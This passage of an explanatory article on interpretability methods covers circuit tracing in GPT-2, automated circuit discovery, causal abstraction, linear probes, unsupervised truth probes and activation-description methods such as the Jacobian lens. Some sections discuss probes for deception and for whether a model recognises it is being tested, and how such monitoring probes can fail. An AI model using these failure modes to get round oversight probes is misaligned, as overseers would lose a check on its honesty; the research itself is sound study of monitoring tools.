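- **Whether they copy names in general.** The researchers took the model's early representation of a name and calculated what each head would write if it attended to nothing else. The same name came out among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

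The copying test is the most useful for ruling out rival descriptions because it works for names in any grammatical role, so a head that only boosted indirect objects would fail it. Two other heads had the opposite effect in the patching experiment. The same tests showed that these heads lower the score of whatever name they attend to.

The name movers must avoid "John". Path patching located four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence where the name movers attend. When Wang and colleagues patched these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John", so the researchers named them *S-inhibition heads*, S being the subject. The heads could be passing on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To identify which, the researchers used the kind of test that the refusal example needed, building prompts that reversed one signal but not the other. Both signals mattered, but position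 mattered more. They then patched the earlier heads that supply the position. Changing the position produced at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name and keeping the position produced less than 8%.

Some of the other labels have weaker support. Wang and colleagues labelled the *duplicate token heads* largely because these heads attend to earlier copies of the same token, and say they skipped further checks for lack of time. *Induction heads* were already known for continuing repeated patterns, but that label can be right about what they do elsewhere and still misdescribe their role in this circuit, where later heads use their output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared.

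The finished circuit has 26 heads (the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28). When every other head's activation is replaced by an average value, the circuit keeps 87% of the original logit difference. It did worse on a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checks that performance falls equally in both. A search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the two results differed by 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference of 3.56. Removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because *backup name movers*, which normally do little of this work, took over.

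### Automated circuit discovery

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have automated it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods, which treat the model as a graph with a connection from each component to every later one that reads its output. By the paper's count, GPT-2 small has about 32,500 such connections. One method, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection it substitutes the corrupted value, measures how much the model's output changes, and permanently deletes the connection if the change is below a threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit.

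Testing connections one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate every connection's effect at once, with the same kind of first-order approximation as gradient times input. Other methods train an on-off switch for each connection to keep the behaviour with as few connections as possible.

None of these methods labels the components it finds, and a list of components may reveal very little about what those components compute. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), one gradient-based method applied to Google's Gemma-2 models returned identical sets of components for indirect object identification and a Boolean logic task. Circuits for different tasks had little in common at the level of individual neurons, so the overlap is partly due to attention heads and MLPs being coarse units.

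A circuit with a good score may carry out more than one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a search for a circuit in GPT-2 using an even mixture of indirect object prompts and prompts that ask the model to continue a sequence. The resulting circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. The circuit for sequences alone scored −0.47 on indirect objects, which is worse than replacing all the model's activations with corrupted ones. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its score couldn't tell that it covered two tasks with such different circuits.

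### Adding labels with attribution graphs

One way to add content is to build the circuit from labelled features instead of heads. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *attribution graphs* of this kind in 2025, and Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe how they work:

1. Train a second network, a *transcoder*, to reproduce the model's computation using units of which only a few are active at a time. Each unit serves as a feature.
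2. Run one prompt and record the active features.
3. Calculate how much each feature directly adds to later features and to the output. Because the contributions add up, this is fairly straightforward.
4. Draw features as nodes and contributions as lines, then prune millions of lines down to a readable few.
5. Label the features and group those that seem to play the same role.

In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku received a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, headache and abdominal pain, and had to name one other symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances". The model might have linked the prompt's words directly to that symptom, or first represented the likely diagnosis, preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. The graph showed a route through features labelled "preeclampsia". When the researchers suppressed those features, the top answer became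 "decreased appetite", a sign of biliary disease, for which the graph also had features.

This experiment shows that the preeclampsia features affected the answer. Garbling is an unlikely explanation, since the model switched to a sensible answer for a competing diagnosis. But the same switch would be expected if the features represented "high blood pressure in pregnancy" rather than preeclampsia. Prompts about pregnant patients with high blood pressure but no preeclampsia would help to distinguish the two labels.

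An attribution graph has other weaknesses as evidence. It covers one prompt and describes the transcoder's version of the computation. Unlabelled error terms contain whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that a label that predicts when a feature is active has only correlational support, and that automatic scoring can rate even features of random structure highly.

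### Testing a hypothesis with causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* starts instead with a proposed algorithm. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network, then swaps that part's activations between two runs. The algorithm passes the test only if the output changes as it predicts.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a researcher hypothesises that it first computes *a + b*, holds the sum in a certain activation, and then adds *c*. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies the activation from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now compute 9 + 3 and answer 12, which isn't the correct answer to either problem.

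| What the activation holds | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum *a + b* | 12 |
| Only *a* | 9 |
| The complete sum | 15 |
| *a* and *b*, stored separately | 12 |

Ordinary patching would record only that the output changed, so it would not distinguish between three quite different changes. In this test the researcher checks for a particular answer, so an answer of 12 rules out the second and third rows of the table, but not the last. To rule out the last row, the researcher would have to look for a smaller part of the activation that carries *a* alone, so that swapping it gives 9.

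The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps, over many pairs of inputs, that give the predicted output. Researchers often search for the directions automatically, adjusting them until the swaps give the predicted outputs. This makes a high score weaker evidence of how the model works, because a flexible search might find a direction that gives the right outputs by a route the model doesn't normally use. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call success on such tests necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model implements an algorithm.

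### How many circuits fit

Many explanations of the same behaviour can get perfect scores. The tiny XOR network from the first section had many working circuits and many places for each algorithm, and such ambiguity is common. When Méloux and colleagues varied the size of such networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the circuit with the fewest parts didn't narrow the choice to one in their experiments.

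Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a subnetwork that could do the indirect object task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits they found had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both scored 100%. They shared only 96 connections, about 4% of their combined total, which is close to the overlap expected by chance. After 20 searches, only 11 connections were common to every circuit.

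They extracted a circuit of three connections from those 11, and it scored 86.7% by itself. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. The head appears to be one of the two that, according to Wang and colleagues, lower the scores of names. With everything else switched off, it receives no information about where to attend, so it may simply suppress every name in the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "John" would be suppressed more and "Mary" would score higher. If the head does work this way, the small circuit differs from the published one in its algorithm as well as its location.

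Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are present and active in the model at once. Their experiments show only that many subnetworks *can* do the task. When they removed subnetwork A's connections from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though more than 90% of subnetwork B remained. So B does not take over when A is removed. Either the connections they share are crucial, or B works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

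Chen and colleagues' argument that the three-connection core is dispensable has a similar problem. On the full task, removing all three connections from the circuits already found cut the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded those connections found no circuit scoring above 80%. The search succeeded without them only when the task was split by sentence pattern. But within one pattern the right name always comes in the same place, so a circuit could succeed by always picking the name that comes first.

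There is also some evidence that part of the variety among circuits comes from the search for them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits for subject–verb agreement in rarer and more common words, in five models. The circuits for the two kinds of word differed only about as much as circuits from repeated samples of one kind. Also, when Chen and colleagues required one method's circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just produce the right name, the lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% to 34%.

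Sun and Toneva test whether two models use the same algorithm, which doesn't require finding a unique circuit. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its known circuit, then check whether the internal representations of one model's variants can be distinguished from those of the other's. A score of 1 means they are indistinguishable. On the indirect object task, the average score was at least 0.73 within each of two families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, but only 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier work that traced different circuits in the two families. The method can't identify the algorithm, and it needs a reasonable circuit to start from, but it supports claims about whether two models use the same algorithm without settling which components carry the behaviour.

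### Whether a circuit is the only seat of an ability

Queloz and Beckmann use this kind of evidence to argue against what they call the *localisation fallacy*. The common assumption that an ability is located in one place supports this fallacy. Suppose researchers find a reliable circuit that a model uses for addition. They see that the circuit is inactive on some other sums and conclude that the model has no sound method for those. This follows only if no other circuit could do the job, and showing that the first circuit is sufficient doesn't show that it is indispensable.

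*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Someone who found only the estimating pathway could label it correctly and still wrongly conclude that the model was guessing.

The logic is right, and it requires only that other circuits be possible. Experiments are needed to show how often the fallacy leads to a false conclusion. Queloz and Beckmann treat Chen and colleagues' circuits as the clearest challenge to the idea that a behaviour is located in a single place, but the backup name movers are better evidence because they actually take over in the running model. Some abilities also seem quite concentrated. In another of Queloz and Beckmann's examples, Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer to handle ordinary sums, months,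 weekdays and hours of the day.

### Prediction without uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues' practical reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts well. The indirect object circuit led to a successful prediction. Because the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues expected that repeating "Mary" as well would confuse the model. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. They admit that somebody could have found these prompts without the circuit.

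The same account led to a correct prediction for one intervention but a poor one for another. If the name movers produce the answer, removing them should ruin it, but performance dropped by only 5%.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains part of the reason. The evidence for most circuits comes from patching one component at a time, which leaves some combinations of component outputs untested. Suppose two heads have outputs *a* and *b*, both normally 0, and the second copies the first unless someone overrides it. One hypothesis is that the model's output is *a + b*, and a rival is that it is *a + b + a(b − a)*.

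| Intervention | *a* | *b* | *a + b* | *a + b + a(b − a)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the first head to 1 and let the second follow | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set only the second head to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set the first head to 1 and hold the second at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The hypotheses predict the same result for every patch of a single head, whatever value the researcher chooses, but different results when the researcher sets the values of both heads. Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single patches leave undetermined if components influence one another linearly and the output is a polynomial of degree 3 or less. With two components, single patches fail to constrain 30% of the dimensions along which such hypotheses can vary, and with five components, 71.4%.

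In 185 runs on three real models, single patches always gave some evidence about this class of hypotheses, but it was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction showed up more than ten times as strongly (in mean square) when the researchers patched both places together as it did with single patches.

Kadu and colleagues then tested the published circuit directly, by changing an S-inhibition head while controlling a name mover's output. The name mover's effect on the answer changed by only 2.62% of its usual size in the median run, and a repeat on 24 new prompts gave similarly small changes. In this case, the effect measured with a single patch did hold in a new situation. They call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was unresolved.

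The practical reply therefore holds for some interventions and fails for others. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which interventions a claim covers and which rival explanations the evidence can't separate. If the remaining explanations all predict the same result for a planned change, it doesn't matter which is true. Claims that an ability is absent are much riskier, whether the evidence is that a circuit is inactive or that someone has deleted it, because they require that nothing else in the model could do the same job. Wang and colleagues, for example, discovered the backup name movers only by removing the regular ones.

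## Probes: whether a named concept can be read from activations

Patching finds parts of a model that affect a behaviour, and researchers then have to work out what those parts represent. With a *probe*, researchers name the concept first, such as "this word is a noun" or "this statement is true", and train a simple classifier to read it from activations. If the classifier succeeds, the concept is *decodable* at that place in the model. Researchers also train probes to detect deception and use probe directions to score training data.

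The researcher chooses a probe's label before seeing any activations, so a labelled result isn't necessarily an identification, even though it looks like one. High accuracy alone doesn't show that the label fits what the probe reads, or that the model uses that information.

### Training a linear probe

The most common kind is a linear probe, which computes

*p = σ(w·h + b)*

Here *h* is an activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output *p* is the probe's estimate of the probability that the concept is present. The weights form a direction, so the probe's score depends on how far the activation extends along that direction.

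1. Collect texts and label each one for the concept.
2. Run the model on them without changing it, and save the activation at a chosen layer and token.
3. Adjust *w* and *b* to make the labels as probable as possible, with a penalty for large weights.
4. Test the probe on texts that played no part in training.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses this method to check whether activations separate right from wrong answers to medical questions. Mass-mean probing is even simpler because it requires no fitting. It sets *w* to the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it.

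Step 4 is essential because a linear probe can nearly always fit the labels perfectly when each activation has 4,000 numbers and there are only 200 training texts, even if someone assigned the labels by coin toss.

To compare layers, researchers train a separate probe on each layer, using the same texts, and see which probe is most accurate on the test texts. Many report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

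A failed probe is weak evidence that the concept is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that failure shows only that a linear probe can't read the property at that layer and token. For example, if an activation stores two yes-or-no facts as separate numbers, a linear probe can read either fact but not whether exactly one of them is true. A probe may also fail because the data are too few or too noisy. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) calculates how strong a signal has to be before a failed probe counts as evidence of absence.

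### When the probe learns the task itself

A flexible enough classifier can learn to do a task itself from any activations that preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes for parts of speech do this, using ELMo, an early language model, and a set of 45 grammatical tags.

For comparison, a *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

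| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe was a tenth of a percentage point more accurate on real tags and far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced its accuracy on random tags to 80.6% but barely lowered it on real tags.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. That would also help a probe predict real tags, since many English words nearly always have the same tag.

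*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. A real tagger has to notice that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while the best model for a control task just memorises the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how compactly it lets someone encode the labels, which automatically penalises complicated probes. These disputes are mostly about large probes. Using a linear probe and testing it on new words avoids much of the problem.

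### Information the model doesn't use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Joshi and colleagues accept that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a model uses the information a probe can read. They delete that information and check whether the model gets worse at its task. To delete it, they train a linear probe for the property, remove the probe's direction from every activation, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the edited activations. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

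They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words predicted after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
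| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe for phrase starts did much better than guessing, but deleting that information did not reduce the model's performance. This is a real example of the "only what" position from the first section. Removing part-of-speech information, however, lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions.

Removing a property can also remove information correlated with it. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its output stage. For part of speech, this fully restored performance, so the loss of that property was enough to explain the drop.

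The finding about phrases is limited to a test in which BERT could see the words it was predicting, which makes the task easy. When the researchers hid the words, removing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with less than half a point for random directions. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly at this layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may use them mainly in earlier layers. They also report no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and how much removing that property harmed prediction, but they tested only six properties, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

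### When the label names the wrong property

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for truth and collects 400 statements. The 200 true ones are things nearly everybody believes, such as "Paris is in France", and the 200 false ones are things hardly anybody believes, such as "Paris is in Peru". Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *c* be +1 for a commonly believed statement and −1 for any other. Suppose also that the model's activations encode *t* and *c* equally strongly, plus noise, and that a probe can put any weight on each.

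| Probe's score | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is in Peru" | "Lightning can strike the same place twice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*t* | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| *t* + *c* | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2*c* | +2 | −2 | −2 |

The last statement is true, but many people disbelieve it. All three probes perfectly classify the training statements and any new ones of the same sort. Training favours *t* + *c* because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for *t* + *c* and 4 for each of the others. On true statements that people disbelieve, that probe's score is 0 plus noise, so it does no better than chance. It would do worse than chance if the activations held common belief more strongly than truth. A truth probe like this would fail in the cases where an overseer needs it most, when the model has information that people get wrong.

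The obvious remedy is to train and test on statements where truth and belief differ, but a probe can be accurate on these and still respond to belief. For example, the score *t* + 0.5*c*, where *t* is truth and *c* is belief, ranks every true statement above every false one, so its AUROC is 1. Yet the score still changes when only belief changes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) makes this point with the same arithmetic and recommends measuring the change directly, by editing a text so that only the unwanted property is different.

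Klein trained probes for opinions of the service in restaurant reviews. In the training sets, praise for the service went with praise for the food 90% of the time. On one Qwen model, rewriting only a review's comments on the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the usual gap between scores for good and bad service, depending on which of several probes of equivalent accuracy was used. Without the correlation in the training data, the range for the best probes fell to 2% to 28%.

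A probe can even respond to a property with no natural connection to its concept if the two correlate in the training data. In ordinary product reviews, whether reviewers refer to themselves is unrelated to sentiment. When Klein selected reviews so that the two correlated, adding or removing words like "I" typically moved the sentiment score by 12% to 17% of the gap.

Removing the unwanted property's direction before training the probe helps. For a probe that distinguishes surgeons from nurses in short biographies, this cut the effect of changing the person's gender from 22% of the gap to 7%, with equivalent accuracy. But it works only for unwanted properties that someone has thought of and labelled. The edits are also imperfect. Klein used two language models to check that each edit changed only what it should, and the models often disagreed.

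Other tests check whether a probe works on new material. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), which covers 25 models, requires a direction for grammaticality to work on grammatical phenomena absent from the probe's training data and not to predict other properties that correlate with grammaticality. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists checks for probes that may only be detecting vocabulary, such as testing them on paraphrases and on words left out of training.

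A probe can also reflect the researcher's wording. Several groups have built probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, by subtracting its average activations on ordinary-looking prompts from those on prompts that announce a test. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) presents the same tasks in 36 combinations of wording. Directions from the same combination were almost identical across different tasks, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but the average similarity between directions from different combinations was 0.37.

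Two published studies disagree about whether larger models recognise tests better or worse, and both answers fall within the range that Noël got on four Qwen models just by changing the wording. Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from differences between the models. Averaging over many wordings would make comparisons between models more reliable, but adding test items would hardly help. The usual test set is also flawed, because its "test" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and its "ordinary" ones are real user requests. A direction with no information about testing can score fairly well because the formats differ.

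### Searching for truth without labels

A truth probe would be most valuable for questions that people can't answer, but those are also the hardest questions to get truth labels for. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use logic instead of labels. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so a truth probe should give them probabilities that add up to 1.

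Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. The probe then gives the two texts probabilities *p⁺* and *p⁻*, and training minimises

*loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

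averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises pairs that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering ½ to everything. The final answer is yes if the average of *p⁺* and 1 − *p⁻* is above ½.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe trained without labels answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% after a prompt full of wrong answers, while the probe's accuracy held up. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be so consistent.

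That argument turned out to be wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can do equally well. Take any property *g*, for instance whether a question has an even number of letters, with *g* = 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let the probe output *p⁺* = *g* and *p⁻* = 1 − *g*. Then

*p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) = g − g = 0, and min(g, 1 − g) = 0*

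so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to every question is just *g*. The consistency requirement doesn't favour truth at all.

The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and many of the probes learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another, they added to each prompt a randomly chosen statement that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

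Farquhar and colleagues' data fit two descriptions of that feature. The probe might be detecting Alice's opinion, but they note that it might instead be detecting whether the word for her opinion matches the word at the end of the text.

Random words at the end of a prompt are an unnatural test. A subtler experiment used a prompt explaining that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the consistency probes then predicted Alice's wrong answers on company texts, but two other unsupervised methods, which don't use consistency, stayed accurate. One of these, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, generally agreed with the consistency probes more than chance would predict. It seems that these methods mostly find whatever differs most prominently within the pairs once the effect of the "Yes" and "No" endings is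 removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise argues that the original method implicitly assumes the next most prominent difference will be knowledge.

Stricter logical requirements may not help much in distinguishing truth from other concepts. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and a coherent set of beliefs would pass the same logical tests as the truth. Labels can rule out some of these sets of beliefs, but only on questions where people know the answer and the beliefs imply a wrong one.

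### Intervening along a probe's direction

Steering or patching along a probe's direction adds evidence that the model uses what the probe reads but, as with the refusal direction in the first section, doesn't show that the probe's label is correct.

To patch a single direction *v*, researchers replace only that direction's strength and leave the rest of the activation alone:

*new h = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v*

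where *h′* is the activation from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that such a patch can produce exactly the expected output without showing how the network normally works. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x*. It has three hidden units with values *x*, 0 and *x*, and

*output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit*

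The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal. Patching from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the *x* = 5 run. The patch appears to succeed completely, although it never changed the third unit, because the difference in the first unit between the two runs made the second unit nonzero.

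Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. They searched one MLP for a direction carrying the order of the two names, although the earlier circuit analysis had found that this MLP contributed little. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the *whole* MLP increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the running total passed the same check, with reductions of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

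In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They show that the third unit in the copying network also fails the check. Patching that unit without the part that the output weights ignore gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything.

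Wu and colleagues are right that the check can reject a good direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that, in the copying network, which direction is the real one depends partly on how the network is described. But the comparison with the whole MLP doesn't rely on that check, and it is good evidence that the MLP normally contributes little to this task.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn that comparison into a general test. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. In the GPT-2 case, that opposite effect from the rest of the MLP would have to be about 55 points. The excess comes largely from how researchers find the direction. Many use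 a search that rewards bigger changes in the output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz made the search match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. Ordinary probes are less prone to this problem because they are trained without regard to the effects of interventions.

It is still unclear how often real models have dormant pathways that an intervention can exploit. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models that stayed dormant on every test prompt. When these pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, searches for an effective direction on a gendered-pronoun task relied mainly on them in 81% to 100% of successes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their normal range. The figure was about 30% for an unmodified Qwen model on a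 grammar task, but only after Liu and Chen barred the search from the most likely directions. Their test is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia don't rule out pathways of that kind.

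## Describing in words what an activation represents

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already named. Other methods describe an activation in words, so in principle they could find something nobody had thought to look for. Researchers built these methods for identification, but a readable description doesn't identify what an activation represents until evidence rules out other descriptions.

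### Labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder

As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the training of a sparse autoencoder rewards only accurate reconstruction of activations from a few features. It would succeed just as well if none of the features made sense to a person, so the labels have to come afterwards:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record how active the feature is at each token.
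2. Collect the passages where it is most active.
3. Have a person or a language model read those passages and write down what they have in common.
4. Score the label. A language model that sees only the label and some other text predicts where the feature will be active, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real activity.

OpenAI researchers first automated this procedure for single neurons in GPT-2, and others later applied it to sparse autoencoders. Step 4 can expose a bad label, but only on the kinds of text it uses. Suppose a feature is active on "sword" and "crossbow". If the scoring texts all come from museum websites, the labels "weapons" and "medieval weapons" will lead to the same predictions and get the same score. A text about grenades would separate them. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers acknowledged this limit. The label also may not fit the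 many places where the feature is weakly active, because step 2 shows the feature only at its strongest.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no labelling step, because each of its directions comes with a token from the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic to find what a model is disposed to say. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final layer changes when each number in an earlier activation changes slightly. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts:

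*J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t*

To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by *J* and then apply the steps the model normally uses to turn its final activation into token probabilities:

*scores = softmax(W · norm(J·h))*

Here *norm* rescales the numbers and *W* converts them into one score per token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across many contexts. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer.

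*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article with a small reproduction, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the model had to work out "spider" without seeing the word. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

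Such a readout might mean that the activation represents the animal, or just that the model is getting ready to say the word. *J-Space* reports that Anthropic's researchers tested this by exchanging the strengths of two lens directions. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6, which wouldn't be expected if the direction only promoted the word "ant". Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia, so that direction isn't tied to one fact about the country. But the swaps are unreliable. In a systematic test, they produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

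Another swap shows that a good label can still cover only part of what the model does. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction in its activations with the "French" one. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The direction seems to represent the language, and naming an author depends on it, but writing in the language must depend on something else.

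The lens also misses some concepts. Gurnee and colleagues say that it finds only those that correspond to a single token, and that its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) analyses which features the lens favours and tests the theory on small models and open language models. The lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those for which a small change grows as it passes through the network and has consistent effects. This is unsurprising, because the lens averages effects across contexts. If a direction raises the score of "Paris" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero and "Paris" won't appear in the list. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent from the model.

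### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026) and applied it to several of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA uses two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The *verbaliser* turns an activation into a description, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from the description alone.

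The verbaliser's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of the numbers that would normally represent that token. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear formula converts its last activation into a guess, *ĥ*. Both models train to reduce the same loss:

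*loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²*

This is the squared distance between the real activation and the guess. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

*FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)*

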